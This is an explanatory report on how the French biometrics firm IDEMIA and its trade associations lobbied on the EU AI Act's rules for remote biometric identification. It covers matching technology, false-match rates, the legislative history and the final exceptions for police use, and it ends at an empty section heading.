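# IDEMIA's lobbying on the EU AI Act's rules for remote biometric identification

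## What is remote biometric identification, and what stake does IDEMIA have in it?

IDEMIA is a French company that sells face, fingerprint and iris recognition to police forces, border agencies, airports and private firms. Between 2020 and 2024, the European Union worked out the AI Act, which regulates uses of artificial intelligence according to their risk. One of the most disputed questions was whether police may use live facial recognition cameras in public places such as streets and stations. Digital rights groups asked for a complete ban, but IDEMIA, its competitor Thales and their trade associations argued against it. The Act, which came into force in 2024, prohibits live use by police but allows exceptions.

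Remote biometric identification (RBI) is the legal term for finding out who someone is, usually at a distance and without their participation, by comparing their face or another bodily trait with a database. Much of what people call facial recognition falls outside that definition, and so does much of what IDEMIA sells. How much the company stood to lose from a ban therefore depends on technical distinctions.

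### From a face to a match

Face recognition software first finds the face in a camera image. A neural network then converts the face into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give more similar lists than photographs of different people do. The software compares the new template with one or more stored templates and calculates a similarity score for each pair. It counts any score above a set threshold as a match.

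Somebody has to choose that threshold, and any choice will lead to some errors. Two images of the same person can score low because of poor light, an odd angle or ten years of ageing, and images of siblings or lookalikes can score high. A high threshold makes the system miss people it should find, while a low one makes it match the wrong people.

Biometric verification compares one face with one stored template to check that a person is who they claim to be. Phone unlocking works this way, as do airport gates that match a traveller with the photo on their passport chip. Identification compares one face with many templates to find out whose it is. *Remote biometric identification* (EDRi, 2023) explains that the database may be a short watchlist or a national identity register. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, campaigned for a full ban, but its technical account is useful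 regardless. It warns that some suppliers describe identification products as "verification" because the word sounds less risky.

### How many innocent people does a camera flag?

Suppose a hypothetical system at a railway station scans 50,000 passers-by in a day against a watchlist of 1,000 people. It makes 50,000 × 1,000 = 50 million comparisons. If its false-match rate is one in a million comparisons, it will produce about 50 false matches that day, nearly all of them involving different people with no connection to the list.

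Suppose also that ten people on the watchlist walk past. Moving the threshold changes both how many innocent people the system flags and how many wanted people it finds.

| Threshold | False-match rate per comparison | Innocent people flagged | Wanted people found, out of 10 | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Middle | 1 in 1 million | about 50 | 9 | 15% |
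| High | 1 in 10 million | about 5 | 7 | 58% |

At the middle threshold, roughly six in seven alerts point to the wrong person, even though the system finds nine of the ten people it is looking for. This happens because almost no one who walks past is on the list. Lengthening the list to 10,000 names brings the number of innocent people flagged at this threshold back up to about 500. EDRi also notes that misidentification becomes more likely as databases grow.

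Verification behaves very differently. If the same 50,000 people went through passport gates, the system would make only 50,000 comparisons, one for each traveller. A false match there would let an impostor through. Even if every traveller carried somebody else's passport, a rate of one in a million would admit 0.05 impostors on average. (Lookalikes would do better than that, since a fraudster can choose whose passport to carry.)

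A headline accuracy figure cannot replace this calculation. For example, IDEMIA Public Security's *CSR Report 2025* gives a figure of 99.93%, which it credits to tests by the US standards institute NIST. A police force could not work out from that number alone how many false alerts to expect at its own threshold, with its own watchlist and cameras.

### Real-time, post and remote

In real-time RBI, capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, as with live cameras that alert officers nearby. In post RBI, the search happens later and uses recorded material. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of guidance on the AI Act, gives the example of investigators who, after an incident during a stadium match, compare faces from the stadium's cameras with a database to identify the offenders. Another example is searching for a burglary suspect using footage from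 a private security camera.

Real-time and post RBI can use identical matching. EDRi argued that timing makes no salient difference to human rights, and that post RBI can be worse because it lets the authorities reconstruct where a person went and whom they met over weeks or months. The false-match arithmetic applies equally to stored footage, which supports part of this argument. But investigators working from a recording have time to check a candidate before they approach anyone, while officers who receive a live alert may have seconds. The Act prohibits only real-time use by police and treats post RBI as a high-risk system, which is legal but subject to duties such as record-keeping and human oversight.

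"Remote" is the hardest word to define, because no particular distance makes a system remote. The European Commission looks at whether people actively participate. It does not consider a camera at a stadium entrance remote if it checks each visitor against a list of banned fans, because visitors have to step in front of it to get in. It also excludes a "smart corridor", in which cameras recognise people who have registered beforehand and let them walk into a venue without stopping, while staff or automatic doors turn away everyone else. EDRi took the opposite view of a very similar arrangement, arguing that a system of ceiling cameras that flags anyone at an airport who has not enrolled is remote, because it scans everybody in view and the people who never enrolled had no real chance to consent.

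The corridor and the airport ceiling systems are almost the same technically. The industry calls this kind of identification "facilitation use". The companies and their associations lobbied over the definition of RBI as well as the ban itself, and IDEMIA's accounts help explain why.

### What IDEMIA sells, and to whom

IDEMIA's oldest customers are the police. It signed its first contract with a national police force, for fingerprint recognition, in 1967. It delivered its first automated border gate with face recognition in 2004 and launched a platform for analysing video and images in 2015. IDEMIA Public Security, the division that now holds the biometrics business, says that 57 countries use its criminal justice products and that its customers include more than 30 border agencies. INTERPOL, through which the police of 196 countries cooperate, bought a fingerprint system from the company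 in 1999, a face recognition system in 2016 and a combined system in 2019. INTERPOL's current version can run up to a million biometric searches a day.

Advent International, a US private equity firm, owns IDEMIA Group. According to Biometric Update's *Amadeus emerges as suitor for Idemia PS*, Advent split the group into three divisions at the beginning of 2024: Public Security, Smart Identity and Secure Transactions. The French company IN Groupe took over Smart Identity, the passport and identity card business, in July 2025. IDEMIA Group says Secure Transactions provides payment and connectivity technology to more than 2,000 banks, mobile operators, carmakers and other firms. Nearly all of the AI Act negotiations took place before the split, so IDEMIA lobbied as a whole group, not just as the part that sells to police.

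The EU is also an IDEMIA customer. In 2020 its agency eu-LISA, which runs the large databases for borders, visas and police cooperation, chose IDEMIA and the French IT company Sopra Steria to build the shared Biometric Matching System. This system stores fingerprints and facial images and compares them for the EU's other databases. IDEMIA Public Security (2025) announced in August 2025 that the matching system had gone live, together with the EU's Visa Information System, and said it expected the matching system to become one of the largest biometric systems in the world.

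The system does both kinds of matching. When a traveller from outside the EU first arrives, the authorities register their biometrics and search them against the databases the law allows, which is identification. On later checks, the authorities can confirm that the traveller is who they claim to be, which is verification. Since the traveller stands at a border post and presents a face or a finger, neither step appears to be RBI on the Commission's reading, and a ban on RBI would not have affected the contract.

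eu-LISA chose IDEMIA for the contract the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the company was building central EU infrastructure throughout the negotiations. This gave it standing in Brussels and regular dealings with officials. It is not evidence that the contract affected the law, because the Commission, the Parliament and the member states wrote the law, not eu-LISA. Matthew Cole, the chief executive of IDEMIA Public Security, did promise in its 2025 report to go on contributing to the development of regulation, "as we did in Europe with the AI Act".

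### Which products would a ban have touched?

The rules on remote biometric identification never threatened IDEMIA's payment cards, passports, border gates or building-access terminals. Payment cards do not involve searching a crowd, and the other products are used for verification. The border gates compare a traveller with a passport photo, and the terminals check employees' fingerprints or faces before letting them into a building. All of these products require the person to take part actively.

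A ban would have affected IDEMIA's police products that can identify people in a crowd or on a recording. Banning only real-time RBI would have closed the EU market for live watchlist cameras. Banning post RBI too, as EDRi wanted, would have affected much more of IDEMIA's existing business. Its police search systems handle facial images as well as fingerprints, and a search is post RBI when the image comes from a security camera in a public place.

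Whether a video investigation tool such as the company's Augmented Vision is used for post RBI depends on what officers do with it. IDEMIA Public Security advertises that Augmented Vision can manage 50,000 cameras at once and lets officers go through 72 hours of video in one hour. Officers carry out post RBI if they use such a tool to match faces in the footage with a database of known people, but not if they use it to follow a red coat or a number plate. The European Commission also excludes software that groups the faces within footage from a single crime scene, as long as nobody compares them with an outside database.

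There is no published figure for IDEMIA's income from RBI. The closest is a breakdown of the €711 million in revenue that IDEMIA Public Security reported for 2025, of which 40% came from public security and justice, 40% from travel and transport, and 20% from access control. Public security and justice therefore brought in about €284 million worldwide. An EU ban could have affected only part of that, because this business line includes fingerprint systems, mobile identity checks and criminal background checks, and because the division does much of its business in the United States.

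The travel line is just as large. A ban that covered only the police would not have affected most of it. A ban on all use of RBI in public places could have covered airport systems that recognise enrolled passengers as they walk, if lawmakers had also adopted EDRi's definition of "remote". So IDEMIA had at least as much money at stake in the definition as in the police exceptions. These are 2025 figures, however, and the balance between the lines may have been different during the negotiations.

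### A change of owner

Advent put IDEMIA up for sale in 2023, reportedly hoping for up to €6 billion for the whole group. Early in 2026, the press estimated that the Public Security division alone was worth €2 billion to €3 billion. On 29 April, Amadeus (2026), a Spanish company that supplies booking and airport technology to the travel industry, announced that it intended to buy the division for €1.2 billion, and possibly a further €150 million later. It expected to complete the purchase in mid-2027, subject to regulators' approval.

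The deal has since moved forward, but it has probably not closed. According to Bolsamania's *Amadeus compra Idemia Public Security por 1.200 millones* (2026), a Spanish financial news report of 23 July, Amadeus has "formalised" the acquisition. Given the timetable, that most likely refers to a signed contract rather than a transfer of ownership. On 1 October, IDEMIA's *New Travel Industry Coalition Calls for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) still listed the two companies separately, as founding members of a group that wants EU law to allow more biometric travel. This is only weak evidence that the sale is still pending, because a subsidiary can join a coalition under its own name.

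Thales, the defence and electronics group that owns the identity company Gemalto, is IDEMIA's main French competitor in biometrics. It had expressed interest in buying IDEMIA's Public Security division, according to Bloomberg's *Amadeus Said to Eye Bid for Advent’s Biometric Security Arm* (2026).

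## How did the EU rule on live facial recognition change?

The European Commission first considered a wider ban than the one the EU adopted, one that would have covered companies as well as the police. In January 2020, journalists obtained a draft of the Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence, a policy document that sets out options before the Commission proposes a law. Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* reports that the draft included the option of banning facial recognition in public spaces for a fixed period, such as three to five years, while officials worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. Such a ban could have stopped Germany's plan to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

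The Commission was far from committed to the ban. Samsel (2020) reported in *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years* that the Commission, in its draft, called the ban "far-reaching" and warned that it might hold back the technology. The draft also listed other options as more likely, including binding rules for high-risk uses and changes to safety and liability law.

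The Commission left the temporary ban out of the White Paper it published on 19 February. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reports that Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, instead announced a debate about which circumstances, "if any", might justify the technology. The White Paper treated RBI as high-risk, which meant requirements on areas such as training data, accuracy and human oversight, according to Biometric Update's *New EU AI strategy puts remote biometric identification in high risk category*. In September 2020 the Commission had still not ruled out a ban, according to Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn't completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*.

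The Commission consulted the public on the White Paper from 19 February to 14 June 2020 and received more than 1,250 replies, according to AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020). On RBI in public spaces, 28% of respondents wanted a general ban and 29% wanted specific EU rules or guidelines before anyone used it. Another 15% would have allowed it in certain cases and under conditions, and about 5% asked for requirements beyond those in the White Paper. Only 6% thought that no further rules were necessary, and the rest had no opinion. The replies showed support for regulating RBI but no majority for banning it, though respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not measure European public opinion.

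### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its Article 5 banned real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Two of these allowed police to use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children, and to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.

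The exception for finding suspects was the broadest. It covered the 32 kinds of offence listed in the rules for the European arrest warrant, the procedure by which EU countries hand suspects over to each other. These include terrorism and murder, but also fraud, corruption and forgery. The exception applied only if the country concerned punished the offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

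Under the proposal, a court or an independent administrative authority would have to approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, the police could start first and request approval during or after the use, with no deadline for the request. The exceptions would apply only in countries that passed a law to permit them.

The proposal classed private companies' use of real-time RBI, and anyone's use of post RBI, as high-risk but did not ban either. Its definition of RBI referred to identifying people "at a distance" when the user did not know beforehand whether they would be present, but it had no test of whether those people actively took part. That left room for argument over whether the definition covered facilitation use at airports.

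### The Council loosens the exceptions

The member states agreed on the Council's position on 6 December 2022. They kept the ban on police use, but a threat to life or safety no longer had to be imminent to justify an exception, and threats to health and critical infrastructure also qualified. They also let police look for suspects in any offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years, even if it was not on the arrest warrant list.

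The final law kept two other changes from the Council's text. The Council described RBI as identifying people "without their active involvement", and the Commission bases its current reading of "remote" on that phrase. The Council also excluded AI used for national security from the whole Act, so the ban does not apply to an intelligence service that uses live facial recognition solely for national security.

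CDT Europe, a digital rights group, urged members of the European Parliament to resist. It warned that police use would otherwise become the rule instead of the exception, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. CDT Europe asked for a ban on untargeted real-time remote biometric identification in public places, while EDRi wanted a complete ban.

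### How Parliament came to support a full ban

Parliament had already shown sympathy for a ban in October 2021, when it passed a non-binding resolution against automated recognition of people in public places by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. The EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban in June 2021, so supporters of a ban had the backing of public institutions as well as campaign groups.

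Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the Act. Benifei supported a full ban, while Tudorache at first accepted exceptions for police. Their joint draft, published in April 2022, left the Commission's rules on remote biometric identification largely unchanged. Tudorache later backed the ban.

His change mattered because the social democrats, Greens and Left together held well under half the seats in Parliament. With Tudorache's liberal group, Renew Europe, they had about half. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, still wanted exceptions for missing children, terrorist attacks and serious crimes.

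On 14 June 2023, the full Parliament rejected the centre-right's attempt to restore those exceptions, then adopted its position on the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The final vote overstates support for the ban because it was on the whole text, and many centre-right members voted in favour after losing on facial recognition.

Parliament's text banned real-time RBI in public places for everyone, without exceptions. It also banned post RBI on footage of public places, unless police had a court's prior authorisation and were looking for someone in connection with a specific serious crime that had already happened. Parliament defined "serious" by a list in the EU treaties that includes terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime. Read literally, that list leaves out ordinary murder. This version would have cost companies such as IDEMIA the most, because it covered private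 customers and restricted police searches of recorded footage.

### The compromise

Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The deal departed from the full ban that Parliament had supported in June, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Officials settled the technical details by early February 2024. European Sources Online reports that Parliament formally approved the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and that it was published in the Official Journal on 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

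| Version | Who may not use real-time RBI in public | Offences for which police may seek a suspect | Post RBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Police | 32 listed kinds, maximum sentence of at least 3 years | High-risk |
| Council, December 2022 | Police and those acting for them | The same, plus any offence with a maximum of at least 5 years | High-risk |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Everyone | None | Banned, except for police with a court's approval after a serious crime |
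| Final Act, 2024 | Police and those acting for them | 16 listed kinds, maximum sentence of at least 4 years | High-risk, with approval for some police searches |

The final ban keeps the structure of the Commission's proposal, with narrower exceptions and more safeguards. Parliament failed to extend the ban to private companies, but they must still comply with data protection law, which generally forbids processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

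### What may police do with live cameras?

The exception for victims now covers people who have been abducted, trafficked or sexually exploited, and missing people of any age. The exception for threats again covers threats to life or safety only if they are imminent. The wording on terrorism is looser. A terrorist threat may be either "genuine and present" or "genuine and foreseeable", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

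Annex II of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the 16 kinds of crime for which police may look for a suspect:

- terrorism
- human trafficking
- sexual exploitation of children
- drug trafficking
- trafficking in weapons or explosives
- murder and grievous bodily injury
- trade in human organs or tissue
- trafficking in nuclear or radioactive material
- kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking
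- crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court
- seizure of aircraft or ships
- rape
- environmental crime
- organised or armed robbery
- sabotage
- participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of the other listed crimes

The final list of crimes omits fraud, corruption and forgery, which were all on the Commission's original list. Whether a crime meets the four-year sentence threshold still depends on national law, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*. An environmental crime could therefore justify live facial recognition in one country but not in another.

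Police can use live facial recognition under these exceptions only if their country has passed a law permitting it. A country can choose to allow only some of the exceptions or set stricter conditions, and it must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them.

The police then have to assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public part of an EU database. They also need approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must check that the use is necessary and proportionate. The approval has to limit how long the police use the system, where they use it and whom they look for.

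In an urgent case, the police may start without approval or registration if they have already done the rights assessment. They must request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, as DATUREX (2024), a German data protection consultancy, sets out. The police must also report each use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. They may never rely on a match alone to make a decision that has a negative legal effect on someone.

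The Act allows real-time RBI only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. This limit affects accuracy as well as privacy. At the middle threshold in the station example, searching for one person instead of 1,000 would cut expected false matches from about 50 a day to 0.05, although the cameras would still have to scan everybody's face.

Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, saw a gap in these safeguards. He pointed out that developers can test remote biometric identification in real-world conditions without a rights assessment or registration if they do so inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised testing scheme. According to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, he thought this could allow the use of an unregistered system in an emergency.

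### What does the ban leave alone?

Article 5 prohibits police from using real-time RBI but does not prohibit companies from selling it. IDEMIA can therefore offer live systems to police in countries that adopt the exceptions, and it can export them. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, exclude border control areas from the definition of publicly accessible places, so much of IDEMIA's border business would fall outside the ban even if its products counted as RBI.

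The Act also allows ordinary identity checks. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), an online edition of the Act, police and border officers may use databases to identify someone who refuses to give their identity or cannot prove it. The Act does not require prior authorisation for this. Handheld fingerprint or face readers used in such checks therefore do not face the same restrictions as street cameras.

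### The rules for recorded footage

Parliament would have banned post RBI except for serious crimes, but the final Act allows it, with conditions on police use. When Parliament announced the December 2023 deal, it said that police would use post RBI only to search for people convicted or suspected of a "serious crime". The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, refers only to "a criminal offence". Even a minor theft could qualify, although the search must still be strictly necessary for the investigation.

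For a targeted search, the police must obtain approval beforehand or request it within 48 hours. An administrative authority can give it, provided its decision is binding and open to review by a court. The Act requires this authority to be independent when it approves the use of live cameras, but not when it approves a targeted search.

Police need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption probably covers the most common search, in which a detective has an image of an unknown burglar and checks whether the face matches anyone in the police database. Police forces buy systems like IDEMIA's for this kind of search. Approval matters more when police already know whom they are looking for and want to trace that person through stored footage.

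Every police search using post RBI must be linked to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person. Officers must record each use in the police file and submit annual reports to the supervisory authorities. Two people must normally check a match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this check for the police if it would be disproportionate. Countries may pass stricter laws.

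### What has happened since 2025?

The ban on real-time RBI has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices. The guidelines are not binding, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. Police cannot avoid the ban by adding a minor delay to a live system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A place can be publicly accessible even if it is privately owned or visitors have to meet conditions to enter.

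Enforcement has barely begun. A Future of Privacy Forum overview in the same series found that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice in the first year. It gives August 2025 as the start of enforcement, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's rules on fines took effect a year before its rules on market surveillance.

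In that report, published in May 2026, the Commission reviewed whether the list of prohibited practices needed to change. Most member states at a consultation meeting saw no need, and nine confirmed this in writing. They mainly said that they had too little practical experience to judge, so their answers don't show that the ban works well.

France has considered using the exceptions. Its law for the 2024 Olympics let software analyse camera footage to detect events such as crowd surges, but excluded facial recognition. In 2025 the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced a working group on legalising live facial recognition. The French parliament would have to pass a law to give the police new powers, and that law could not go beyond the purposes in Article 5.

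The EU has amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The Commission proposed the AI changes in November 2025, and Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, left the ban on real-time RBI and its exceptions unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

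The Omnibus did affect biometric companies in other ways. For example, it lets developers use sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems. The Act previously allowed this only for high-risk systems, so the change could help suppliers of biometric verification, which is not high-risk. Developers must show that other data would not work and must protect the sensitive data they use.

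The larger change was that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as RBI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay includes the police rules on post RBI, so until then the AI Act does not require police to get approval for searches of recorded footage. National law and EU data protection rules still apply.

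If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a model in the EU before the December 2027 deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This favours established suppliers such as IDEMIA over newcomers, although a new matching algorithm might well count as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, including the police, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

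## What did IDEMIA and its trade associations ask for?

IDEMIA says it helped to shape the AI Act, but most of the known detailed requests came from its trade associations. In IDEMIA Public Security's *AI Act’s Impact on Law Enforcement*, an interview with its chief technology officer, Vincent Bouatou, the company says it was "fully engaged in the development of the regulations as the voice of the industry". The interview is undated, but Biometric Update's *New CTO for Idemia Public Security* reports that Bouatou got that job in November 2024, so the interview probably appeared after the Act entered into force.

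Bouatou makes this claim as marketing, while explaining why police forces should buy from IDEMIA, and adds that this engagement sets the company apart from its competitors. The only authorities he names as past partners are CNIL, the French data protection authority, and NIST, the US standards institute, neither of which negotiated the Act.

Web searches found no IDEMIA reply to the White Paper consultation, no feedback from the company on the 2021 proposal, and no record of its meetings with Commission officials or members of Parliament about the Act. They also found no IDEMIA entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of lobbyists. The searches did not cover the register itself or the Commission's feedback portal, so the documents may well exist. One documented contact came after the law had passed, in January 2025, when IDEMIA and the Commission's AI Office both took part in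 an industry talk on the prohibited practices, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*.

There is even less evidence of what Thales asked for. The company has said in general terms that people will accept biometrics only if companies and governments use the technology responsibly and openly, but no Thales submission on the Act's biometric rules was found either.

### What IDEMIA told the French regulator

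IDEMIA set out its own position during the negotiations, but in response to a French consultation rather than an EU one. In March 2022, it replied to a consultation by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on "augmented" cameras, which use software to analyse footage automatically (IDEMIA, 2022). IDEMIA regretted that the CNIL had left out facial recognition, and described the technology as one of the future functions of such cameras. It accepted that there was a European consensus for banning systems meant for mass surveillance. It wanted a strict legal framework for police use, especially in real time.

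Some of its proposals were strict. The law would contain a closed list of permitted detection functions, and an independent ethics officer would work alongside the camera operators. Suppliers would need a certificate from a body such as the CNIL or the national cybersecurity agency to sell the software in France. IDEMIA had a commercial reason to want this. It complained that Chinese, Russian and Israeli competitors faced looser data rules, and hoped a label would turn the cost of compliance into an advantage. It also asked for more freedom to keep footage to train its algorithms.

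IDEMIA admitted that the value of cameras for live monitoring was more disputed than their value for investigations. It argued that software would help, and gave the example of the attack on a church in Nice in October 2020. A camera covered the site, but the police learned of the attack from a witness who pressed an alarm. Software that detects violence might have alerted them sooner. Facial recognition would have helped only if the attacker had already been on a watchlist.

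The company also claimed that only people already in a database could trigger an action by a biometric identification system. This is wrong because it ignores false matches like those in the station example. IDEMIA said that a human operator should check each alert, which would leave very few errors. That would help, but in the same document IDEMIA described human operators as biased and hard to monitor.

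### Who ran the associations?

Eurosmart, the Brussels association of the digital security industry, produced the most detailed papers. Its undated page *Who we are* names IDEMIA's Alban Feraud as president and lists a Thales executive, Philippe Proust, on the board. Terrapinn's conference biography *Alban Feraud* (2025) says he was president from 2021 to 2023. Eurosmart replaced him with John Boggie of the chipmaker NXP on 10 March 2023 (Eurosmart, 2023). An IDEMIA employee therefore led Eurosmart when it published its November 2022 paper, but not when it published its September 2023 paper.

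ICCC's *Alban Feraud*, another conference biography, shows that Feraud worked on regulatory affairs in IDEMIA's public security and identity unit while he was president. That job put him close to the police business, but his work at Eurosmart centred on digital identity, and nothing shows that he wrote the papers on the AI Act.

IDEMIA kept a seat on the board after his presidency. In May 2025, Eurosmart (2025) still listed Feraud as IDEMIA's representative and Proust as Thales's. A year later, Eurosmart (2026) listed Feraud as the representative of IN Groupe, which had bought IDEMIA's passport and identity card business, and IDEMIA no longer had a seat.

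In July 2021, Eurosmart had 25 member companies, including Samsung, Qualcomm and Infineon, as well as laboratories and research institutes. Most of them made chips or secure hardware, or tested other firms' products. IDEMIA and Thales probably had more at stake in police facial recognition than nearly all the other members, so it is plausible that they influenced this part of Eurosmart's work. The papers contain no record of who drafted them.

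The Secure Identity Alliance (SIA), a smaller group of identity technology companies, elected Philippe Barreau, an executive vice president of IDEMIA, as its chairman in January 2020 (Secure Identity Alliance, 2020). It is unclear whether he still held the post when the SIA commented on the AI Act 18 months later.

### The first comments, in July 2021

Neither association made the ban its main subject at first. Most of the requests in Eurosmart's *Feedback on the proposal for an AI Act* (2021) concerned the definition of AI, technical standards and cybersecurity certificates. Eurosmart discussed live identification in one short paragraph, where it questioned why the Commission would let private companies use it but prohibit the police from doing so. Eurosmart did not say whether the EU should restrict the companies or allow the police to use it too.

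The Secure Identity Alliance (SIA) published its comments, *Artificial Intelligence (IA) Technologies*, on 29 July 2021. It did not discuss the Article 5 ban or where police should be able to use RBI. It objected to the duties for high-risk systems, above all the checks a product would have to pass before sale. The SIA feared that assessors would gain access to trade secrets, and warned that developers might respond by selling weaker versions of their software in Europe. It also wanted the EU to build a large test database and a testing body similar to NIST. These comments are evidence of lobbying over the cost of selling RBI.

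### Four safeguards in place of a ban

By November 2022, members of the European Parliament had tabled amendments for a complete ban on live police use. In Eurosmart's *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the association asked them to reject those amendments and keep the Commission's three exceptions as they stood. It said that it shared the concern about mass surveillance, and offered four safeguards:

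- Police would follow the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, justify the size of their watchlist and open their logs to the authorities.
- Suppliers would build in a limit on the number of people a watchlist could hold, which police could not exceed.
- The system would record who added or removed each person and why, in logs that nobody could alter, and would keep them for at least 12 months.
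- Governments would notify the Commission before setting up a system and report on its use every year, and the Commission would decide whether it complied with EU law.

These requests went further than the Commission's proposal. A cap on the watchlist could have limited the number of false matches, but Eurosmart did not suggest a maximum. The police would propose the size of their own list, and the supplier would set the limit to match.

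A cap on the list, however low, also would not stop the cameras from scanning everyone who walks past. Critics who objected to the scanning itself had no reason to accept this offer.

### After Parliament voted for the ban

Eurosmart published its next paper in September 2023, three months after Parliament adopted a full ban and while the three institutions were negotiating the final text. Eurosmart (2023) again asked them to restore the Commission's version of the rules on live use, this time without mentioning its four safeguards. It argued that the Commission's text already limited the risk of mass surveillance "drastically".

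Parliament had also restricted searches of recorded footage, and Eurosmart wanted those limits removed entirely. It cited the British police's "golden hour" principle to argue that investigators need to examine evidence quickly, and said that waiting for a court's permission would slow them down. This is one of its better arguments, since a suspect can leave the country in a day. But it is a stronger argument for letting police search first in urgent cases and seek approval soon afterwards than for requiring no approval at all.

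Eurosmart added that the "serious" crimes for which Parliament would allow such searches seemed undefined. The EU treaties do list these crimes, but each country's criminal law still determines much of what a term like organised crime covers, so Eurosmart had reason to expect differences between countries.

The third request concerned exports. Parliament's text would have stopped European companies from selling live or post RBI systems abroad. Eurosmart replied that buyers would turn to suppliers from countries with weaker privacy rules. It also argued that Parliament had used the wrong legal basis, because the AI Act rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, not foreign trade. It said existing export controls on surveillance technology already allowed case-by-case assessment.

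The export ban could have mattered more to IDEMIA than the rules for police in Europe. At least 30 of the 57 countries that use its criminal justice products are outside the EU, though not all of them buy facial recognition. Eurosmart's claim about existing controls is open to doubt, because the passage it quoted covers items designed for "covert surveillance", and a police force could argue that visible street cameras are not covert.

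### When does an airport gate "verify" a traveller?

In the dispute over the definition of RBI, Eurosmart wanted the law to treat what it called "one-to-several" matching as verification. For example, 20,000 travellers might enrol their faces so that they can pass through an airport gate without showing a document. When a traveller walks up to the gate, the software compares their face with all 20,000 templates, and the gate opens if it finds a match.

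At a false-match rate of one in a million, an impostor at an ordinary passport gate has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. At the gate with 20,000 templates, a person who never enrolled has about a 2% chance of matching somebody on the list. The airport can reduce this chance by choosing a stricter threshold or by loading only the passengers on the next flight. For a flight with 180 passengers, the chance is about 0.02%. Even so, the software is searching a database for an unknown face, which is identification in the technical sense.

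Eurosmart had itself used the word in that sense in its 2022 paper. It asked lawmakers to exempt facilitation use from the definition of remote biometric identification, arguing that enrolled people had agreed to take part. It did not class the same gates as verification until 2023.

Parliament's amendments explain the change. Parliament had excluded verification systems from RBI, but its explanatory text described verification as "one-to-one" and indicated that enrolling people beforehand did not automatically exclude a system from the definition. A gate that searched 20,000 templates could therefore have counted as real-time RBI if it worked at a distance. Parliament's ban also covered companies, so an airport could have been barred from using a gate classified this way.

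Eurosmart proposed defining a verification system as one that works "in close proximity" and whose sole purpose is to confirm whether a person who presents themselves has permission to enter. Under this definition, the system could compare that person with a whole reference database, provided the operator knew beforehand who might come.

There is a good case for exempting such a gate, whatever it is called. The enrolled travellers chose to take part, they know when the camera is looking at them, and the airport is not searching for suspects. The difficulty is with travellers who did not enrol. EDRi objected to ceiling cameras because they scan these people too. Eurosmart's 2023 definition would probably not have covered those cameras, because it required each person to come forward. Its 2022 description was broader and included systems that let people move through an airport without stopping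 at a checkpoint. Cameras in such a system may also capture someone who is walking beside an enrolled passenger and has not agreed to be scanned.

Eurosmart had also taken a stricter view of database searches earlier. In *The EP Intergroup on AI and Digital* (2020), a paper for a group of members of Parliament, it said that one-to-one systems should prevail over searches against a database, to avoid processing too much personal data. It was discussing online identity, so this does not directly contradict its later position on airports. But the same reason applies at the airport gate, where a passport chip would let the airport check a traveller without searching everybody else's templates.

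A related dispute was whether the law should classify systems by what they can do or by what their owners use them for. Some amendments would have covered any system "capable" of identifying people. Eurosmart objected that these would make ordinary laptops and smartphones high-risk, because many of them can recognise a face. That is a fair criticism of loose drafting, but relying only on the declared purpose has a weakness too. Eurosmart had pointed out in 2021 that a live recognition system for dogs in public places could be used on humans without much modification.

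### Would European police misuse the technology?

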